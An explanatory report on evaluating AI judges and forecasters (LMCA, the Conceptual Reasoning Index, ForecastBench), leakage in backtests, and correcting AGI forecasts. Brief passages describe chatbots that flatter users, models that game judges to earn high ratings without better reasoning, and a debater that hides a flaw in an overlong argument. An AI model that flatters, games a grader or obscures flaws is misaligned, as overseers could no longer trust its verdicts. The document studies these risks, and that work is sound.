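In 2025, Cooper and colleagues had AI systems rate the critiques in their dataset using the human raters' rubric. One of the largest mistakes concerned the argument about Aunt Dahlia. Claude Opus 4, then one of Anthropic's best models, gave 0.9 to the critique that the experts had rated at or near zero. Its analysis was fluent and confident. It correctly described the premise as a statement of what someone believes, but still concluded that the premise "smuggles in" a moral claim. The researchers call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without much reasoning. Showing the models some rated examples first made them reason more carefully and prevented some of these mistakes.

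The researchers took pairs of critiques of the same position and checked whether each model ranked them in the same order as the experts did. When a model reversed a pair, its error was the difference between the experts' two ratings, so reversing critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 counted as an error of only 0.02, and reversing critiques rated 0.95 and 0.05 counted as 0.90. The best model, GPT-5, had an average error of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. Newer and larger models generally did better.

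The models were worse at giving the right absolute score. Only a few leading models had a lower squared error than a rater who gave every critique the dataset's average score, a little over 0.3. A model that ranks critiques well can still do badly here if its scores are too generous or too extreme. This matters more to an author who wants to know whether an objection rated 0.9 is a serious problem than to a researcher comparing models.

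Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, helped surprisingly little. It lowered Claude Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 and raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, each with a margin of error of about 0.02. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers had trained this ability mainly on mathematics and code, and that it didn't transfer to this task.

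A later test was more favourable to written reasoning. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.065 when it gave only a number and 0.050 when it wrote out its reasoning first. This is compatible with the 2025 result, because the models in that test wrote an analysis before scoring even without extended reasoning. Writing some reasoning may help a lot even if writing more adds little. Newer models may also make better use of written reasoning.

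### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) combine three tests into a single score. They work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and at Anthropic.

| Test | Weight | What the model does | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 60% | Rates critiques, for comparison with expert ratings | 85 |
| ACCoRD | 20% | Gives probabilities or preferences that should fit together | 100 |
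| DTBench | 20% | Answers multiple-choice questions on decision theory | About 100 |

Random guessing gets zero on the index. Weighting the three ceilings gives

$$0.6 \times 85 + 0.2 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 100 = 91$$

LMCA is a larger version of the 2025 dataset, with 1,461 critiques of 560 positions. According to Epoch AI, a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Even an ideal judge would score below 100 because the experts' ratings are noisy. A perfect correlation doesn't require identical ratings, although Cooper and colleagues write that a model with a score of 100 would have replicated the human ratings perfectly. If the experts gave three critiques 0, 0.2 and 0.4 and a model gave them 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the correlation would be perfect. A model could therefore do very well on LMCA and still rate bad critiques far too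 highly.

ACCoRD measures whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. For example, it asks one copy of a model for the probability of A and another copy for the probability of A and B together. The second answer shouldn't be higher than the first. AI systems wrote nearly 14,000 such checks, and the index uses the 567 that the researchers checked and approved. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) found that models often fail similar tests, and that larger models aren't always more consistent. When one fact implied a broader one, smaller models were more likely than larger ones to correctly give the broader fact the higher probability. The paper warns against concluding from this that larger models reason worse overall. As with human forecasters, inconsistent answers are a reason for distrust, but consistency doesn't show that a forecast is accurate.

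DTBench concerns choices that reveal something about how similar agents, such as copies of the same AI system, will behave. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expected you to take that box and leave behind a second one containing a thousand dollars. Philosophers disagree about whether to take both boxes, but questions about what a particular theory recommends have correct answers. According to Epoch AI, the score is based on 407 questions with objectively correct answers, and guessing would get 40% of them right. Another 130 questions, about which choices a model favours, don't count towards the score.

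As of 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. The leading companies' scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024. Another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly, so that test barely distinguishes the best models now. If Opus 5 did about as well, about 19 of its points came from DTBench and about 54 came from the other two tests, out of the 71 available on those two. Most of the remaining room for improvement is therefore in judging arguments and staying consistent. Cooper and colleagues loosely expect LMCA to begin to saturate around August 2027.

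A model at the ceiling would agree with the experts about as well as their noisy ratings allow, but the experts could still be wrong. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques, so a model could get a high score partly by learning her views about what makes a good objection. In the 2025 version, she also rechecked the ratings that differed most from those of the best AI judges. This probably caught some mistakes, but it may also have moved her ratings towards the models'. Anthropic helped with the project and its model ranked first, which is another reason for outsiders to repeat the test with different raters. They can ask Redwood Research for the data, which isn't public.

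The index also doesn't measure how well a model finds objections, a skill that a good reviewer needs. Cooper and colleagues have a way to test this, in which one model writes a new critique of a position and another rates it after seeing the existing critiques of that position with their expert ratings. They report that the second model's ratings are fairly accurate and hope to add the test to the index.

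In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models to avoid risky gambles with money and other resources. They included LMCA and DTBench among their checks for side effects of the training. Anyone who adapts a model for use as a reviewer would be wise to run similar checks.

### Training a judge

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to improve a smaller model, Qwen 3.6-27B, using the expert ratings. The model rated each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9. Because a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or digit, the researchers could take its rating to be the average of the digits, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives 60% to "2" and 40% to "3", for example, its rating is 2.4. The researchers then trained it to put most of the probability near the expert's rating. This method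 doesn't require experts to write explanations, which takes much longer than rating.

The model's performance on critiques it hadn't seen in training improved in all five splits of the data. The model closed about half of the gap to Opus 4.8. In one split, longer training cut the ranking error from 0.111 to 0.053.

Most of the improvement came from rejecting bad critiques, especially those written by AI systems. The table covers critiques that the experts rated 0.1 or below in one of the test sets.

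| Source of the weak critique | Number | Average rating before training | Rated 0.9 or more before training | Rated 0.9 or more after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The untrained model may have mistaken fluent, confident writing for good reasoning. But AI-written text in general would probably fool it less than the table suggests, because the dataset's creators deliberately included weak critiques that AI judges tended to overrate.

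The trained judge could have learned only to penalise the style of AI systems. The researchers tested this by rewording the critiques, and the trained judge kept its advantage. With Mandarin translations, it did worse than the untrained model in two of the five divisions. Longer training improved its Mandarin results in another division, so stopping training too early may explain part of the problem. These results make it unlikely that the judge had only memorised wording, but it could still rely on shallow features that remain after rewording, such as how specific a critique is.

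A judge like this could already help an author who asks an AI system for 50 objections and wants to discard the worst 40. The results are weaker evidence that it can pick the better of two good objections. The researchers would like to use such judges to train other models to argue better, but they expect those models to find ways to get high ratings without reasoning better. Similarly, an author who keeps rewriting a text until an AI judge approves of it may end up with a higher rating but no better reasoning.

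### AI systems as forecasters

Forecasting is a cleaner test of AI systems because forecasts can eventually be checked against outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing comparison of AI systems with human forecasters. In October 2025, superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 and the best AI system had 0.101 (lower is better). From the trend in scores, the institute projected that AI systems would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028, so they may already have done so. Professional forecasters also beat AI systems in Metaculus' tournaments through the first half of 2025.

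Comparisons like these need many questions, and good questions take people a long time to write. FutureSearch, the company that worked on the *AI 2027* timelines model, has automated writing them. In the system Bosse and colleagues describe, an AI agent reads a news article or company report, searches the web, and proposes up to seven rough questions. Another agent adds exact rules for settling each one. Other agents then check whether the question is ambiguous, whether an AI system will be able to look up the answer, and whether research and good judgement would improve a forecast. Without web search, the agents tended to propose questions that were already out of date, such as whether a space mission would launch by the end of 2025 when it had been moved to 2026.

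From 2,500 starting texts the system produced 14,073 questions and kept 1,499, most of them due to resolve by the end of 2025. Outside forecasters reviewed 149 of these. They accepted 75%, called 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as flawed. (The paper gives the number accepted as 122, but the percentages and the total imply 112.)

Three copies of Gemini 3 Pro then looked up the answers, and Claude Opus 4.5 settled any disagreements. An expert checked 100 of these answers and found four errors: two answers were the wrong way round, and two questions should have been annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions need annulling, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, and conclude that their questions are at least as good as ones written by people. But the 4% estimate is based on three cases, and its range of 1.1% to 8.4% includes the Metaculus figure.

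Gemini 3 Pro was the best forecaster in the test, with a Brier score of 0.134. GPT-5 scored 0.149 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.179. About 29% of the questions resolved "yes", so someone who knew this and said 29% every time would have scored 0.207. Compared with that baseline, the models had skill scores of 35%, 28% and 13%. These figures can't show how the models compare with superforecasters, who didn't answer the same questions.

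Gemini 3 Pro also had a possible advantage, because copies of it had determined most of the answers. If the forecaster and the resolvers misread a question in the same way, the forecaster would get credit for a mistake. This probably didn't decide the ranking. About 2% of the answers were the wrong way round. If each of those mistakes improved Gemini's score relative to GPT-5's by 0.8, its average would gain 0.016, just enough to cover the actual gap of 0.015, and it is unlikely that every mistake helped it that much.

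The questions covered subjects such as regulation, markets, court cases and the Gaza war, and few concerned science or technology. All were due within about three months. An AI system that does well on them has shown some skill at short-range forecasting, but the evidence that this skill extends to forecasts about AI in 2045 is no better than it is for human forecasters.

### When the answer leaks

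A tester can ask an AI system to forecast events that have already happened, which avoids the wait for new results. This backtest is fair only if the system can't find out or remember the outcomes. If a system was trained on text written in 2026, its forecast of a 2025 election may draw on the actual result, even if the tester tells it to pretend that the election hasn't happened yet.

Web search can also reveal the answer. A search limited to pages from before the election may return an old article with a newer headline beside it, or a page that someone updated later without changing the date. The choice of questions can reveal answers too. Suppose someone in October 2026 collects questions about whether various things will happen by 2030, and keeps only those that have already resolved. Nearly all the answers will be "yes", because such questions usually can't resolve "no" until the deadline.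 A system that exploits this pattern can score well without knowing anything about the events.

A small leak of answers can improve a forecaster's score more than a real improvement in method. Bosse and colleagues found that splitting questions into smaller ones improved a Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. A forecaster would get the same improvement by finding the answers to about one question in 16 and forecasting the rest as well as before.

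Bosse and colleagues avoided most of these problems by writing their questions before the events. They collected web research in late October 2025 and saved it, so that models could make forecasts later from the same information. This let them test Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released after the research was finished. They also told the models that the current date was the date of the research. Saving the research prevents leaks through later searches, but a tester still has to make sure that a newer model's training data ends before the events. The question writers had also allowed deadlines from 15 October, while the research began on 21 October. A tester has to exclude any question due before 21 October, because its answer could already have been online.

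### People checking AI drafts

GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote most of RAND's 2026 review of AGI forecasting from a researcher's outlines, and people checked their work. In the drafts, Sarma and colleagues found wrong publication years, misattributed quotations, references to papers that didn't exist, outdated facts, and claims that were more confident than their sources. Each co-author separately checked every reference before publication. They saw no sign that the models' errors pushed the analysis in a particular direction, though they remained alert to blind spots that several models might share.

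Checking references one at a time is a good way to find invented papers, but it is less likely to reveal that two passages contradict each other or that an explanation conflicts with the details of a source. The published review still contains two contradictory definitions of high-level machine intelligence, and its explanation for the survey's late date for full automation conflicts with details of the source. We can't tell whether a model or a person introduced these problems, since people also make such mistakes without AI. An AI system might help find them. A reviewer could ask it to list every definition of a term in a long report, with page numbers, and check the list in a few minutes.

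### When AI checkers agree

People often try to make AI checking more reliable by asking several checkers and taking the majority view. If three checkers are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time, and adding more checkers that make those mistakes doesn't help.

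FutureSearch's resolvers made this sort of shared mistake. The expert thought that three of the 100 questions needed annulling, which suggests about 45 in the full set, though the sample is small. The three copies of Gemini 3 Pro would have annulled none. They tended to rely on the short summaries in search results without checking whether the question's rules allowed those sources. Opus 4.5 annulled five, but it received only the 131 questions on which the copies disagreed, so it could not catch mistakes that all three made. Also sending a random sample of the unanimous answers to a person or a different model would help catch such mistakes.

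Using models from several companies should make shared errors less common, but it may not remove them. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) compared AI judges of debates and found that leading models often agreed strongly, partly because some came from the same family. Their consensus also didn't reliably match the competition's official scores. The gap was largest for "quality", which in the judges' scheme roughly means saying only what is true and supported by evidence. This is the criterion that matters most when checking forecasts and arguments.

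### Flattery and long arguments

Companies train chatbots partly on what users like, which can teach them to agree with people. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues worried that this might make more advanced models worse judges, and that safety training might make them less likely to question widely accepted ideas. They found that newer models generally judged better. But the models were rating texts from books, blogs and coursework, and a model may be more likely to flatter an author who asks it to assess her own forecast.

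She can test for this by submitting the text twice in separate conversations, once as her own work and once as a rival's. If the rating changes, it partly reflects the model's tendency to please the user. She can also argue against a correct objection and see whether the model drops it. The full title of *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes models that reward their own moral arguments as becoming "decisive but pliable", so a firm verdict may not be stable. In that paper, an AI judge compares pairs of arguments in both orders, with instructions to ignore length and style. Anyone who asks a model to choose between two arguments can do the same, and can disregard the verdict if the model prefers whichever argument comes first.

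Long arguments are hard to check, even for an honest and careful checker. If an argument has 100 steps, exactly one of which is false, and she has time to examine ten at random, she has a 10% chance of examining the false one. Examining every step may not be enough either. If she is 99% sure of each step and her doubts are independent, the chance that all 100 are true is about 37%, even though no single step looks suspicious.

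Beth Barnes described a version of this problem in 2020, in work on having two AI systems debate while a person judges. One side can make an argument so long and tangled that neither the judge nor the other side can find the flaw, even if the other side is sure there is one. Cooper and colleagues think the problem is at least as serious in philosophy as elsewhere. They included clarity in their rubric partly for this reason, though a text can be clear in every sentence and still be too long to check.

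A reviewer can test an AI checker by giving it long arguments in which she has planted a false step. She should count how often it identifies that step and how often it objects to sound ones, because a checker that objects to everything will also find the planted error. If neither she nor the checker can find a flaw in a real argument of that length, this is only weak evidence that it has none. Someone with good independent reasons to reject the conclusion can reasonably keep rejecting it and ask the author for a shorter argument.

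## Recording corrections and building checks into institutions

Finding an error does little good if people go on using the faulty result. In 1998 John Budd and colleagues looked at 235 retracted biomedical papers. Other researchers had cited them more than 2,000 times after the retractions, and only 19 of the 299 citations sampled mentioned the retraction. Medicine has journals and databases that publish retraction notices, but many AI forecasts appear on blogs and websites, where nobody is responsible for telling the original readers that a forecast was wrong.

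### Stating how well supported each claim is

Luke Muehlhauser wrote a guide to "reasoning transparency" for Open Philanthropy in 2017. He advises authors to open with a summary that links to the supporting sections, to point out which considerations matter most to the conclusion, and to state how confident they are in each major claim and why. For example, they may have read several studies carefully, skimmed one, or formed a vague impression from conversations. Readers can then start by checking the claims with the weakest support.

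Marking how likely each part is matters particularly in scenarios, because their authors believe some parts much more than others and readers can't easily tell which. Eli Lifland explains in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that the *AI 2027* team tried to write what they thought most likely on the large questions, such as timing, but had to fill in many details that they thought unlikely. He recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the scenario's AI systems develop.

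The practice takes time, since the author has to work out where each of her beliefs came from, and it makes the text longer. The evidence that it works is mostly anecdotal. AI Impacts found Armstrong and Sotala's mistake because the spreadsheet was public, and titotal found faults in the *AI 2027* timelines model because the code was public. Researchers could test the practice properly with fairly little effort by planting errors in a report, giving half the readers a version with stated confidence levels, and counting how many errors each half found.

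### Saying in advance what would change the conclusion

An author can also state beforehand which evidence would change her mind. Here is a useless version:

> I will revise my timelines if AI progress is significantly faster or slower than I expect.

Nobody could ever show that she had broken this promise. A good version might be:

> I think there is a 35% chance that by the end of 2030 some AI company will be able to replace all its human researchers with AI systems. I also think there is a 25% chance that by the end of 2027 an outside evaluator will report that AI has at least tripled the pace of AI progress at some company. I will raise my first estimate to 60% if that report appears by then and lower it to 27% if it doesn't.

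The numbers are consistent, because $0.25 \times 0.60 + 0.75 \times 0.27 \approx 0.35$. She also commits to lowering her forecast if nothing happens, which is easy to forget. But her statement doesn't cover the case where there is no report because no company let an evaluator in. She could add that she would then lower her forecast only to 32%, and adjust the other numbers to match.

Critics can also make someone else's claim precise enough to be proved wrong. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* did this for Anthropic's prediction of extremely powerful AI by early 2027, and predicted that it would clearly have failed by the middle of that year. The paper also described what its author expected by early 2027 instead, including systems that usually complete an engineer's full day of work on their own. It asked what probability Anthropic had in mind, because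 "we expect" suggests more than 50%.

The closest thing to a test of advance statements comes from psychology, where some journals agree to publish a study before anyone has collected the data. In 2021 Anne Scheel and colleagues reported that 44% of these studies supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Researchers may choose this format for their riskier ideas, which would explain part of the gap, but the gap still suggests that committing in advance makes it harder for researchers to find what they hoped to find. AI forecasters usually have only their readers to hold them to what they said, whereas a journal can hold psychologists to their plans.

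### Dated versions and lists of mistakes

When the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of how fast *AI 2027* was coming true from 65% to 75%, it kept the old figure and added a dated note beneath it. Anyone who had quoted 65% could see what had changed and when.

A correction is more useful if it gives the size of the error. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the author says he had expected AI systems' time horizon to be about four times as long on easily checked software tasks as on METR's tasks. It now seems to be about 20 times as long, and he thinks well over 100 times is plausible. He also points to the post with the old prediction, so readers can check which of his other conclusions relied on it.

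The charity evaluator GiveWell keeps a public page of its mistakes. Such a page covers only the errors that the organisation noticed and chose to list, so it would be unfair to prefer another organisation because it lists none. The main drawback of keeping such a page is that critics can quote it unfairly against the organisation.

Authors should also record their reasons at the time. In January 2026 Lifland reconstructed the history of his AGI forecasts. He had forgotten exactly why he moved from 2050 to 2038 and then to 2035, though he thought it was partly because he spent time around people who expected AGI sooner. Without notes, he can't tell how much of the change came from evidence and how much from the people around him.

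### How the AI Futures authors' dates moved

In 2018, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was roughly 2070. By the end of 2022, it was 2027. The 2070 figure is a guess based on the 30% chance he gave for 2040. The AI Futures Project's forecast history also mixes different events. The November 2020 entry is about a "point of no return", and the November 2023 entry is about automating 99% of remote jobs.

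The *AI 2027* team has since also forecast an "automated coder" and a "superhuman AI researcher", their milestones for replacing an AI company's programmers and researchers, respectively. They define AGI as a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table gives their median forecasts.

| Forecast made | Event | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
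| July–August 2025 | AGI | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | AGI | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

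The AGI dates for April 2026 are approximate because AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports only that the medians moved earlier by about a year and a half. The update also gives early 2032 as Lifland's previous date for the automated coder, although AI Futures Project had earlier put it in mid-2032.

Kokotajlo's December 2030 date is for AGI, while his 2027 date is for a superhuman AI researcher, which should arrive sooner. Comparing the two would wrongly suggest that his forecast moved by more than three years in 2026. His date for the superhuman researcher moved by a year or so between August and November, while Lifland's moved by about three years. The authors' November forecasts of the chance of AGI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

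In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues also changed the conditions of their forecasts, announcing that they would from then on assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. They admitted that they hadn't been clear about this before. Their documentation implied that they allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, while some of them had explicitly assumed no slowdowns. This assumption can make a large difference. If a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that delays AGI past 2040, her overall forecast reaches 50% only when her forecast without a slowdown reaches $0.5/0.7$, or 71%, which could be several years after that forecast reaches 50%.

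### What the newspapers reported

At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo and his co-authors published a new model with later dates, and several newspapers covered it. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, which relays the *Guardian*'s story, reports that they had moved their forecast for AI systems coding autonomously from 2027 to the early 2030s, and their date for superintelligence to 2034.

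In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a list of errors in such stories. Some articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Many attributed the website's default forecast to Kokotajlo, although it used Lifland's inputs. Several compared an old mode (the single most likely year) with a new median (the date by which the event is 50% likely to have happened).

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and 45% later. Her mode is 2027, but her median is 2030, because the total is only 45% at the end of 2029. A journalist who compared the mode from last year's report with the median from this year's would report a three-year delay, even if her forecast hadn't changed.

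The authors accepted part of the blame because they hadn't prominently displayed their old medians or new modes. They added a paragraph about their uncertainty to the scenario's foreword and changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's inputs. The launch had also been inconsistent about timing. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", but its summary began "we think" and described superintelligence by early 2028. With a year in the scenario's title, many people were bound to read it as a prediction for that year.

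### Learning or moving the goal

Sarma and colleagues call revisions like Kokotajlo's healthy signs that forecasters respond to evidence. A sceptic could reply that a forecaster who keeps moving the date can never be wrong. A single revision is consistent with both views, so we have to look at the forecaster's whole record.

The AI Futures authors' record shows several signs of learning. In 2025 they moved their forecast dates later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier. They kept the old forecasts public and graded the original scenario. They also reported when evidence surprised them. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that even the most aggressive version of their model had given a less than 4% chance that AI would speed up progress as much as METR's findings implied. They looked for the fault in the model and admitted they had reached no strong conclusions.

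One change in April looks more like loosening the requirement. Kokotajlo had assumed an automated coder would need a time horizon of three years at an 80% success rate. He lowered this to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a doubling time of four months, the lower requirement alone brings the date about six months closer ($4 \times \log_2 3 \approx 6.3$). He may well be right that three years was too demanding, and he disclosed the change. But a reader who saw only the new date would have thought the whole shift came from faster progress.

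Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland's median moved five times, from 2060 to 2031, and each move was to an earlier date. This pattern suggests he may have been updating too slowly, since a forecaster who can predict the direction of her next revision should make it now. However, a run of real surprises could produce the same pattern.

### RAND's recommendations

The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues argues that outsiders should routinely test influential forecasting models. It proposes that independent researchers rerun models such as biological anchors with different inputs, build competing models with different assumptions, and construct scenarios in which a leading forecast would fail. Someone should also publish a comparison of the assumptions behind each model. This would probably take the fewest resources of these projects, and it would let readers see whether two models agree only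 because they share an input.

The review also recommends that forecasters be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Two of its examples are about benchmarks, which many forecasts rely on. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who contributed problems didn't learn this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. The version of a model that Meta submitted to a public leaderboard was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released. However, the companies have the best data on how far AI systems automate AI research, so a forecaster with no ties to them will usually know less about it.

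The review's summary recommends explicit triggers for reassessing plans, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own. But a later chapter warns against "trip wires" that would automatically set off a response, because people dispute what a threshold means once AI systems reach it, and the right response depends on circumstances. The chapter notes that AI systems have passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks without any dramatic change in policy. The two recommendations are compatible if a trigger requires a decision without determining what that decision will be. For example, a government could require named officials to meet within 30 days of the threshold being reached and publish their decision.

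RAND wrote its research agenda as a request for proposals, so someone would still have to fund the work. Sarma and colleagues concede that if AGI comes within a few years, most of the work will be finished too late to help.

### What institutions have tried

METR carried out the most ambitious outside check so far, at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. The review found that progress was running at about twice its earlier rate. METR could also discount claims that an outsider might have had to accept or reject without checking. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

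Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details could help other developers go faster. His concern is reasonable, but Lifland and colleagues name this report as the biggest single reason for their November revision, so their forecast now depends heavily on evidence that almost nobody can examine. A second evaluator could read the full version and publish only whether it agrees with METR.

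The episode also tested the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, as thinking that Anthropic has already crossed it. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stands against the policy. A company that sets a threshold, measures its own progress and decides whether it has crossed the threshold has a conflict of interest, so the policy should specify who else can make that decision.

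Other companies may offer similar access. In December 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #197* that OpenAI would allow at least some form of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. OpenAI also suggested a shared measure of progress based on how well its models predict text before further training.

Governments have supported a more modest reform, the International AI Safety Report, which first appeared in January 2025 as an annual review and has the backing of 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. Later that year, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why they were adding shorter updates between editions. In less than a year, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, had risen from about 5% to about 25%. In the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, Joshua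 Turner and Kokotajlo called in October 2025 for concrete stress tests of AI policy proposals.

### Objections

Transparency can make a guess look like a finding. In August 2026, Kokotajlo found it striking that three methods of forecasting when the automated coder would arrive, based on time horizons, coding speed and revenue, "independently" gave him nearly the same date. But he had chosen the inputs for all three. Lifland and colleagues admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, though they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing inputs. These disclosures let readers discount the agreement, but someone who sees only the three matching charts probably won't.

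Reviewers are also few, and they know each other. Sarma and colleagues recommend independent checks of forecasts like Cotra's and Kokotajlo's, and they thank both forecasters for feedback on their review. Kokotajlo set one of his inputs partly by deferring to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. None of this is improper, and people who know the subject give the best comments. But new funding for checks will achieve less if the same dozen people do all of them.

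Finally, frequent updates may follow noise. If a forecaster's own uncertainty has standard deviation $\sigma_f$, and new data have an independent error of $\sigma_d$, then with normal distributions she should move towards the data by the fraction

$$\frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sigma_f^2 + \sigma_d^2}$$

If the data point to a date three years earlier than hers and are as uncertain as her forecast, she should move her date 18 months earlier. If they are twice as uncertain, she should move it only about seven months. The size of the change also depends on the reasons for her forecast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that some people expect AGI late because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it. A surprising benchmark score should hardly affect their dates.

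It is hard to say whether the AI Futures forecasters have overreacted. Between April 2025 and November 2026, Kokotajlo pushed his forecast back by more than two years and then reversed the delay, leaving his latest date close to the one he gave in April 2025. Each change may have been reasonable given what he knew at the time. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster described his own position, corrected it after looking at his numbers, and said his views weren't very stable on reflection. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi worries that some people overreacted to METR's report, but thinks many were making changes they should have made months earlier.

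Some evidence favours updating often. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues found in 2020 that the more accurate forecasters in the geopolitical tournaments tended to make frequent, small revisions, while the less accurate ones tended to make rare, large ones or keep their first answer. Those questions resolved quickly, so the result may not carry over to forecasts about AGI. Regular updates also take effort. The AI Futures team planned one every quarter, but the second came out late, in mid-August, because they were busy with other publications and changes to the model.

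### Questions to ask about a report

- What exactly does the author predict, by when, and who will decide whether it happened?
- How confident is the author in each main claim, and what does that confidence rest on?
- Has anyone outside the team rerun the calculations or gone through the premises, and can you read what they found?
- Who paid for the work, and who could remove material before publication?
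- Can you still find the earlier versions, with dates and reasons for each change?
- Did the event, the statistic or the assumptions change between versions?
- Which of the author's earlier forecasts have come due, and who graded them?
- What result would change the author's mind, by how much and by what date?
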